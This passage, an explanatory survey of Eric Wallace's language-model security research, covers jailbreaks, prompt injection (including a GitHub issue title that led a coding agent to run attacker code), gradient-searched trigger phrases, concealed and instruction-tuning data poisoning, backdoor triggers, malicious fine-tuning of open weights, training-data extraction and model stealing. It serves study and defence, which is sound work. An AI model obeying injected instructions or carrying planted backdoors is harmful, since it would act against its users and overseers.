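# Eric Wallace's security view of language models and its influence

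## Treating a language model as a system with attackers

Eric Wallace is a researcher at OpenAI who studies how people can make language models fail on purpose. He did his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, with Dan Klein and Dawn Song. According to a 2023 speaker biography at USENIX, a computing research association, he had earlier spent time at Google, Facebook's laboratory FAIR, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Maryland. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, lists him first among six lead authors and describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. He has also co-led an OpenAI team called Alignment Training. That name may be out of date, since *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the same month that the company was merging its safety and research groups.

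### What an attacker has to work with

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This is written p(next token | all earlier tokens; θ), where θ is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns its input into probabilities. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

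Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune the model on a far smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Most developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training, which teaches the model, for example, to refuse to help with a weapon, happens mainly in these later stages.

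A company that builds a product on the model writes a system message, the instructions that the model receives before any user speaks. After it come the user's messages and, if the model works as an agent that can search the web or read email, whatever those tools return. A person would see these as separate documents by different authors, but the model receives them as one sequence. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents, explains that a software library joins all the messages into a single string, with markers between them. A well-written library prevents text inside a message from forging a marker, but that text can still contain a sentence that reads like an order. Whether the model obeys it depends on what the model learned in training.

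A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should prevent. The user writes it, and the people it may harm are mostly outside the conversation. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in text the model reads, that diverts the model from its assigned task. The user is innocent and often the victim. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which an attacker opened an issue with a specially written title on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means giving people a plausible reason to do the wrong thing.

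In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish a jailbreak, which defeats the model designer's intent, from a prompt injection, which defeats the user's. But Wallace and colleagues also use "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the system message, and call the hidden-text kind "indirect". Chen and colleagues exclude both direct injection and jailbreaks from their study because the user is the malicious party in each. Success rates for "prompt injection" in different papers may therefore concern different adversaries, which is worth checking before comparing them.

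### Threat models and the worst case

An adversary is a person or program that chooses inputs or data to make a system fail. A threat model is a description of what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Any claim that a model is secure depends on a threat model, and small differences between threat models matter a lot.

Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who wants the model to carry out a task planted in untrusted data. The attacker knows the user's request, the rest of the data and the template that joins the messages, but cannot change any of them. Assuming this much knowledge is generous, since a real attacker would often have to guess the request. They also assume the attacker cannot see the model's weights, which is more debatable because they publish theirs. They argue that attacks computed from the weights tend to be gibberish, which a filter can catch, but they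 still report some tests of such attacks.

For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues let the attacker alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files while the defending model works, such as one search result or a downloaded market report. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response. Its goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. Because the attacker is a model in training, it will take any shortcut that earns reward, including edits that no real outsider could make. The researchers therefore enforce the threat model with automatic checks and give no reward for attacks that break the rules.

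Access to the model is the part of a threat model that varies most. Nasr and colleagues distinguish "white-box" access, where the adversary has the weights and can observe the model's internal states, from "black-box" access, where the adversary can only send inputs and look at outputs. Some black-box interfaces return probabilities along with the text, while others return only text, which gives the adversary much less information. Nasr and colleagues assume that the adversary has plenty of computing power. They also assume that the adversary knows how the defense works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They make these assumptions because a test should measure the strength of the defense, and a weak tester makes any defense look strong. Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation, but breaking a secure code would take more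 than any existing computer could manage, and a defense that a rented cluster can break in a day does not meet that standard.

Machine learning has traditionally judged models by average accuracy on a test set, meaning the share of examples resembling the training data that a model gets right. In *Security and Privacy in NLP*, a Stanford lecture on natural language processing, Wallace gives a hypothetical example of what this measure can miss. A spam filter lets through three harmless emails mentioning UC Berkeley. An adversary then adds one nonsense sentence, labeled as spam, to the filter's training data. After the update, the filter sends all three emails to the spam folder.

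Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter sorted 9,900 of 10,000 test emails correctly before the attack, including all ten that mention Berkeley. If it now gets those ten wrong, its accuracy drops from 99 percent to 98.9. An engineer who watches the average will see nothing odd, even though the filter is blocking all of the university's mail.

The same gap exists when the adversary picks only the input and doesn't touch the training data. Average accuracy is the expected value of 1[f(x) = y], where 1[f(x) = y] is 1 when the model f gives the right answer y to input x and 0 otherwise. Accuracy under attack is the expected value of the minimum of 1[f(x′) = y] over all x′ in A(x), where A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the threat model permits. That minimum is 0 if the model gets even one version in a million wrong.

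Adversaries can also try again, and Chen and colleagues allow theirs 800 attempts per task. If each attempt independently had a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^800, or about 55 percent. Assuming independence understates the risk, because Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who refines one attack over a series of queries succeeds more often than one who uses the same number of queries on unrelated attempts.

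### "Attacker-centered NLP?"

The slides for the undated Stanford lecture cite work from 2023. They open with the phrase "Human-centered NLP", meaning language technology designed around its users, and then replace it with "Attacker-centered NLP?" Wallace points out that the features human-centered designers value most also help attackers. Interactive interfaces and explanations offer more places to attack and reveal more about the model. A system that learns from its users takes in private data from some and bad data from others.

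He then lists the steps in developing a language model, in which developers gather pre-training data, create fine-tuning data, train the model, deploy it widely and update it from user interactions. He associates privacy and copyright problems with the data-gathering and training steps. A model that can reproduce a president's birthday word for word can reproduce a private person's social security number in the same way, and the slides show models reproducing a passage of *Harry Potter* and source code under restrictive licenses. Using public data doesn't avoid these problems, since some of it is under copyright and some became public by accident.

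He links model stealing to deployment, where an attacker can use a model's public interface to recover its weights or imitate its behavior. A model that explains itself is easier to copy because each answer gives the imitator more to learn from. He links the last step, updating from users, to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds chosen examples to a model's training data to control its later behavior. Chatbot users supply rankings and corrections that developers may train on, and the slides mention real poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter.

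The lecture's argument is modest. It surveys attacks that Wallace and others had already published, and its three main headings closely follow his own papers. The risks also match the steps less neatly than the slides suggest, since anyone who can put up a web page can try to poison pre-training data too. None of the three parts covers jailbreaks or prompt injection, which became central to his work at OpenAI. The lecture's strength is that it treats security as a concern at every step of building a model. A developer who tests only the finished product for bad answers would miss a poisoned example added months earlier and a customer who is copying the model.

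### Where the idea came from

Little of this framing was new. In their 2006 paper "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley classified attacks partly by whether the adversary corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system. Wallace's spam example also had a precedent at Berkeley. In 2008, members of the same group showed that an adversary who controlled one percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless.

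Later model-stealing attacks had a forerunner in 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models through the prediction interfaces that companies such as Amazon sold. The simplest case is a logistic regression, which returns a probability p such that ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. The customer chooses the input x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the secret parameters w and b. A model with d input features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover it exactly.

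In 2019, Nicholas Carlini, Dawn Song and colleagues studied unintended memorization. They planted a random string of digits in a model's training data, then ranked every possible string by the probability the trained model assigned it. Their measure, exposure, is log₂ of the number of possible strings minus log₂ of the planted string's rank. There are a billion possible strings of nine digits, so a planted string ranked first has an exposure of about 30, while one ranked in the middle, as expected by chance, has an exposure of 1. The models often memorized the planted digits even though doing so did not help them predict ordinary text.

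Nasr and colleagues go further and treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as new instances of problems that adversarial machine learning researchers had studied for a decade, and whose lessons the newer field has largely ignored. Like Wallace, Carlini applied the older view to language models. His 2023 talk, *Computer security in the age of large language models*, divided the subject into machine learning for security and the security of machine learning. Wallace's own contribution consists of specific attacks and one defense, most of which he developed with other people.

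### Who wrote what with whom

In machine learning, the first author of a paper is usually the person who did most of the work. ML Anthology's index page *Wallace, Eric* lists 19 publications, or 15 after merging repeated versions of the same paper. Wallace is first author of one of them, on the worst-case risks of models whose weights anyone can download. The index understates his part because it leaves out several papers he led, including those on trigger phrases and the instruction hierarchy, but he has very often been one of many authors.

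Carlini, Tramèr and Wallace co-authored five papers between 2021 and 2024. Four are about memorization and training data extraction, and the fifth is about model stealing. Matthew Jagielski also co-authored all five. Carlini is first author of three, and Jagielski and Milad Nasr of one each. Wallace is third author of the earliest and well down the author list on the others.

Wallace wrote his papers on attacks through text with different co-authors. He led the 2019 paper on trigger phrases, short strings that force a model to produce an output the attacker chose, with Shi Feng, Nikhil Kandpal, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh. Alexander Wan led the 2023 paper on poisoning, with Wallace as second author and Klein as last. In 2024, Wallace led OpenAI's project on the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that a model learns to apply when instructions conflict. His co-authors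 were Kai Xiao, Reimar Leike, Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke and Alex Beutel. Heidecke had become OpenAI's head of safety by July 2026, when Stan reported his departure.

Several of these people have since moved between rival companies. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, still listed him there fourteen months later, in May 2026. It also lists Nasr at Anthropic, Wallace and Xiangyu Qi at OpenAI, and Song at Berkeley. The paper is weak evidence that they collaborated closely, because the academic authors designed the test and the company researchers mainly gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments.

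Nasr's affiliation is less clear. He appears under OpenAI in October 2025, under Anthropic in May 2026 and under OpenAI again on the GPT-Red paper that July, but papers often come out long after the work, so these dates do not establish the order of his moves. Kandpal, from the trigger-phrase paper, and Christopher Choquette-Choo, from one of the extraction papers, are lead authors of GPT-Red with Wallace. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page of mentors for a research fellowship, also lists Choquette-Choo at OpenAI. Tramèr listed ETH Zürich as his affiliation on *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025. That paper criticizes how researchers test defenses for language models, and its authors include Nasr, Carlini and Tramèr from the extraction work and Xiao from the instruction hierarchy.

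## Attacks through text the attacker supplies: trigger phrases and poisoned training data

An adversary who adds text to a model's input usually has to tailor it to that input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for trigger phrases that can work unchanged in front of any movie review or any encyclopedia paragraph. Finding such a phrase takes skill and access to a model's weights, but people who have neither can use it once the finder shares it.

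### How the search works

They wrote the adversary's goal as an optimization problem:

minimize over t_adv: E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is an ordinary input from a dataset T, and f(t_adv; t) is the model's output when the phrase t_adv comes before t. The adversary wants the output ỹ. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from ỹ, and E averages that loss over the inputs, so a phrase that only exploits a quirk of one review has a high average loss.

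The hard part is that text comes in whole tokens. Someone attacking an image classifier can make every pixel slightly brighter, but no word is slightly different from "the". Testing every token in the vocabulary at every position would take tens of thousands of runs of the model per step. The researchers adapted a shortcut from HotFlip, a 2018 method by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues. A model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each of those numbers changes. If the token at position i has embedding e_i, then swapping in a token with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

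ΔL ≈ (e′ − e_i)ᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at position i. Take invented embeddings of just two numbers. The current token is (0.2, 0.5), the candidate is (0.6, 0.1) and the gradient is (−1, 2). The estimate is 0.4 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 2 = −1.2, so the swap should lower the loss by about 1.2. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way costs less than running the model once.

This straight-line estimate is accurate for small changes, but replacing a word is a big one. The search therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates at each position and keeps those with the lowest actual loss. It starts from a meaningless phrase, such as "the" repeated, and continues over fresh batches of inputs.

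In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word cut accuracy on the "implies" pairs from 89.94 percent, an average over three models, to 0.55 percent. Adding three words cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 percent to 29.1 percent, even though the researchers had barred words that express sentiment. They also found six tokens that made the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same tokens worked nearly as well on a version three times the size.

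The paper's abstract also reports that 72 percent of "why" questions in SQuAD, a reading test, drew a violent answer the researchers had chosen. But they got that rate on a different model from the one they had optimized the phrase against, after shortening the phrase by querying that second model. On the original target, the phrase succeeded on 31.6 percent of 155 questions.

They also used the phrases to find out what the models had learned. In SNLI, the best triggers were words that occur in the dataset mostly in contradictions. Such words, picked by counting and without gradients, brought one model's accuracy on the "implies" pairs below 4 percent. When the researchers cut each SQuAD question down to its question word, the attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time. The model was choosing whatever text looked like an answer to "when" or "who".

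So part of the drop in accuracy on SNLI came from flaws in that dataset, and better training data might have prevented that part. But the method kept working on newer models. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) describes a rerun on DistilBERT in which adding five tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2 percent to 2.4 percent.

### From trigger phrases to jailbreaks

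The same search can find helpful phrases if the target output is the correct answer. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used what they call a variant of the 2019 search to write prompts for models that fill in a blank in a sentence. Wallace was the fourth of five authors. They wanted to know what such models learn in pre-training. With a gibberish prompt from the search, a model called RoBERTa judged the sentiment of movie reviews with 91.4 percent accuracy, against 85.2 percent with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

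Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the search for attacks again in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They showed that an automatic search can find strings that lead safety-trained chat models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, and that strings found on small open models sometimes work on commercial ones. They call their algorithm "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method". At each step, AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position in the phrase, while the newer search tests them at all positions, which worked far better.

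Zou's group cites the 2019 paper from Wallace's group but credits AutoPrompt and HotFlip for the gradient step, so by their own account the paper's influence was indirect. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) instead write, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, that Zou's group adapted the procedure Wallace's group had proposed. Both accounts are fair, because AutoPrompt took its search from the 2019 paper.

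Wallace himself has pointed out similar overlaps. In two comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he directed readers to the 2019 paper, and wrote in one that it "does the same thing" as the work under discussion. Some of the people who rediscovered these phrases may not have known the academic literature.

The title of Meade and colleagues' paper uses "universal" in two senses. In the 2019 paper, a phrase is universal if it works on any input to a given model. Working on other models too is a separate property, called transfer, and the evidence for it in 2019 came mostly from models trained on the same dataset. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 results led people to believe that triggers transfer between chat models in general.

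They tested that belief on 13 open models, measuring how much more often a model answered harmful requests with the phrase than without it. Some of the models had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning or a related method that uses people's preferences between answers. On three of these, phrases from the 2023 recipe had no effect on average. Phrases optimized on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack, and phrases optimized on them usually worked on new kinds of harmful request too, which made those phrases universal in the 2019 sense.

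Meade and colleagues say their findings do not contradict those of Zou's group, and they reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5. They also do not rule out the existence of a transferable phrase. Their searches ran for at most 24 hours each and often failed even on the model they were optimizing against, so a stronger search might have broken models that looked robust. Still, an adversary who finds a phrase that works on one model cannot assume it will work on another.

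### Planting the trigger in training

Phrases from these searches tend to be nonsense, which makes them easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a project based on the 2019 method, attributes the nonsense to the algorithm updating each token separately. Someone also has to insert the phrase into the model's input. An attacker who can alter the training data avoids both problems by choosing an ordinary phrase, such as a product name, and waiting for unsuspecting users to type it.

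The obvious way to do this is to add sentences that contain the phrase and carry the wrong label. A developer who notices the model's odd behavior can find these by searching for the phrase. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, built poison examples that never mention it. Their objective has one optimization inside another:

minimize over D_poison: L_adv(D_adv; θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ)

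The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on clean and poisoned data together, which produces the weights θ*. The outer problem is the adversary's choice of poison. The adversary's loss, L_adv, is low when the trained model makes the desired mistake on D_adv, a set of sentences containing the trigger phrase. Solving this exactly would require retraining the victim after every edit, so the researchers approximated training with a single step. They computed how changing each poison token would alter the weights after that step, and how this would in turn alter the adversary's loss. They then used the dot product from the 2019 paper to choose the replacement token. They started with poison sentences that contained the trigger phrase and kept replacing tokens until none of the phrase was left. Since a real adversary would not know the victim's weights, the researchers averaged the gradient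 over several models of their own.

With 50 concealed examples in a training set of about 67,000, a sentiment model judged 49 percent of negative sentences about a James Bond film to be positive. With 50 unconcealed examples, it misjudged all of those sentences. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The attack was weaker on a text generator, where 150 concealed examples made nearly 20 percent of its passages about the iPhone negative. The researchers' detection methods easily found about half the poisoned examples, but finding 90 percent required inspecting a large part of the training set.

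That attack targeted models with one job. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, asked whether poison in some tasks would spread to others. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, often with data from outside contributors. Wan and Wallace contributed equally to the paper. The earlier method was too expensive for their models, which had up to 11 billion weights, so they reasoned from a simple classifier that gives each word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up. When a training example is labeled positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger phrase's weight w_T is

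∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^{w·x})

where x_T is the number of times the phrase appears and w·x is the sentence's total score. The gradient is largest when the phrase appears often in a sentence that otherwise reads as very negative. The researchers searched existing datasets for texts that fit this description.

One hundred mislabeled examples made a model with 3 billion weights misjudge 92.8 percent of negative texts that mentioned the trigger phrase, on tasks absent from its training. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, which a human checker would accept, the rate was 55.6 percent. The hundred examples were about 2 percent of the training data, which included roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets.

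The abstract also includes a warning that larger models are increasingly vulnerable. That was true of the sentiment attack, where the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. But in a second attack, which tried to make the model fail at any task involving the phrase, the smallest model lost more than the largest, an average of 36.9 points compared with 25.0.

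Wan and colleagues tested two kinds of defense, and both reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Dropping the 6.3 percent of training examples that were hardest for the model to fit removed half the poison. Retraining on the rest cut the error rate to 35.2 percent and lowered accuracy by 3 percent. Stopping training early cut the error rate further but lowered accuracy by 4.5 percent. A developer would have to accept this loss without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the data.

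### Does more data dilute the poison?

Many researchers had measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which makes attacks on big models look impractical. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the adversary would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the required percentage stays fixed, a larger dataset makes the attack harder.

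Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested it by pre-training 72 models from scratch. The team was from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, with Carlini among the senior advisers. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

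Within that range, adding clean data did not protect the model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at larger sizes, growth in training data helps the attacker, who has more places to put them.

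Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and a behavior more useful to an attacker might need more examples. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch to German. The researchers did not test whether their triggers would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that commercial models undergo. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some planted triggers survived later training on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights, but the poisoning rate was 0.1 percent, far above the share of training data that 250 documents make up.

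### An adversary who controls fine-tuning

Once a company publishes a model's weights, an adversary with enough computing power can retrain the model on any data, rather than only slip examples into the company's training data. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Testing whether the released model refuses harmful requests is little help in predicting what it could do after an adversary retrained it. Eric Wallace and Olivia Watkins, who contributed equally, and their colleagues therefore retrained the larger model for harmful uses before the release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

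They assume an adversary who has expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but cannot build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward answers to unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's other abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles with a command line.

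The biology training raised the model's scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on a set of tests from the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The version trained for hacking was barely better than the original. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because of general failings such as poor time management.

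According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area. In their original abstract, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR (2026), they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited.

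That belief rests partly on a comparison with other downloadable models, some of which already came close in biology. The researchers did not retrain those models, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Wallace and colleagues also warn that each new release may add only a little to what is already available while the total keeps rising, so they recommend judging absolute risk as well.

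METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR says OpenAI implemented eight and partly addressed another. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published text, and recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

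METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for a High rating. The older o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures. When METR asked what results would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the retrained model came to them.

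## Attacks that take data or weights out of a model

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, every answer the model gives to customers reveals a little about those weights and the text it was trained on. Wallace worked on several attacks that collect this information.

### Recovering training text from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered word-for-word passages of GPT-2's training data by querying the model. Wallace ran early experiments on memorization and helped check the results by hand. GPT-2 had memorized these passages even though it barely overfits, with a loss only about 10 percent lower on its training data than on new text. That figure is an average, so it can be small even when the model has memorized a few passages. Many researchers had thought such an attack impractical because they associated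 memorization with overfitting.

The attack assumes an adversary who can see the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to text but not its weights. The researchers first had the model write 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third started from an empty prompt, a third had extra randomness in the opening tokens, and a third continued a few words taken from the web.

Most of this text was new, so they then had to guess which passages were copies. A model finds memorized text unsurprising, and perplexity measures surprise:

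perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

Here x_1 to x_n are the tokens of the passage. The perplexity would be 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 1 if it gave every token a probability of one. Low perplexity alone is a poor guide, because "I love you" repeated dozens of times also has low perplexity under GPT-2. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as its size after compression with zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive text the most.

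Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repeated phrase and a news paragraph both have a log perplexity of 0.2, and that zlib compresses the phrase to 40 bytes and the paragraph to 400. Dividing log perplexity by compressed size gives 0.005 for the phrase and 0.0005 for the paragraph. The paragraph is the better candidate for memorized text because GPT-2 assigns it high probability even though zlib compresses it poorly.

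Finally, the researchers took 100 high-ranking passages from each of 18 combinations of prompt and ranking method. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the passages against the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 (33.5 percent) contained memorized text. The best combination, web prompts ranked with zlib, had a rate of 67 percent. Empty prompts ranked by perplexity alone had a rate of 9 percent.

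Much of the extracted text was harmless, such as headlines and software licenses, but 16 passages contained private individuals' contact details. One string of 87 random characters came from a single document, where it appeared ten times. In another test, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every web link that appeared at least 33 times in one document, while the smallest reproduced none. All this text was already public, which was one reason the researchers chose GPT-2. They were concerned that the same method would work on a model trained on private email.

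### Safety training hid the problem in ChatGPT

By 2023 the public mostly used chat models, which answer questions instead of continuing the text they receive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried the older attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Wallace was eighth of ten authors. They counted text as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. Only 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's output was memorized by this measure, compared with 0.85 percent for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

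The researchers then found an odd kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop replying conversationally and produce text resembling a raw web page. They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. They estimated that an adversary with more money could extract about a gigabyte. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9 percent contained memorized details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

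A follow-up test gives the clearest evidence that safety training had left the memorized text in place. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent of them exactly, while its sister model completed 75 percent. Anyone who relied on this usual kind of test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized almost nothing.

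In a post about the work, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, a particular attack on that flaw. Their example is a website that inserts users' input directly into its database commands. A filter that blocks one destructive command stops one exploit, but an attacker can find another command. In ChatGPT's case, the odd prompt was the exploit, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorized its training data and could stop behaving like a chatbot. If OpenAI trained the model to refuse that prompt, the memorized text would still be in the weights.

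The researchers therefore recommend testing both the finished product and the model from before safety training. They concede that failures in the earlier model can be misleading, because safety training is meant to correct them. Their exploit was also narrow, and it did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

### Removing duplicates before training

One way to reduce the vulnerability itself is to make the model memorize less. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) traced much of the GPT-2 attack's success to repeated text. Developers usually remove identical web pages from their data, but the same quotation or advertisement can appear on thousands of different pages. The models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the relationship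 were a simple power law, how often a passage came out would grow with the cube of the number of copies.

They then compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on an ordinary web dataset and the other on the same dataset without its repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the first reproduced 1,427,212 distinct training passages of 400 characters, and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Both models came from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), by Katherine Lee and colleagues, who found that removing duplicates does not make a model worse at predicting text and sometimes makes it better.

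Deduplication is only a partial fix. Kandpal and colleagues looked at exact copies, so a phone number that appears in several differently worded sentences could survive. Results also depend on how thoroughly developers deduplicate. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on deduplicated data and one not. They estimated that an adversary could extract about 6.76 million distinct 50-token sequences from either version, and they blame a deduplication method that was too coarse.

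A stronger option is to train with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect the model. This usually makes the model less accurate and training slower. It also protects a secret less well if the secret appears in many examples, because their effects add up, so Kandpal and colleagues recommend removing duplicates even when using differential privacy.

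### Whole books, and what courts make of them

Extraction from commercial models still worked in 2025, and on much longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models. A. Feder Cooper, the paper's co-first author, was also an author of the ChatGPT paper. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text. They recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 to get the text, but not Gemini or Grok.

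These are the most striking results, and the choice of books helped, because the researchers mostly picked titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized heavily. They tried eleven books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when they repeated it in December 2025, three months after warning the companies.

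Such results matter in copyright cases. In the United States, a developer can defend unlicensed copying as fair use, especially if it turns the material into something new. Ahmed and colleagues summarize two rulings, in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, which found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Extraction experiments could supply such evidence in a later case. A defendant might reply that ordinary users do not jailbreak a model to read a novel, an argument that fits the Claude result better than the Gemini one.

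A German court went further in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It found that text memorized inside a model can be an infringing copy, as can the text the model outputs. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If higher courts uphold it, the distinction between an exploit and a vulnerability will have legal consequences, because a filter that stops a chatbot from reciting lyrics will leave the copy in the weights and so will not satisfy the law.

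### Solving for a model's last layer

Weights are harder to extract than data. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of weights from commercial models. Wallace was the twelfth of fourteen authors and by then worked at OpenAI, whose models were among the targets.

The attack uses the last step of the model's computation. Just before choosing a token, the model has condensed everything it has read into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. It multiplies this by a matrix of weights W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

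z = Wh

The model then converts the scores z into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h has only a few thousand numbers. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and the way they depend on one another reveals the length of h.

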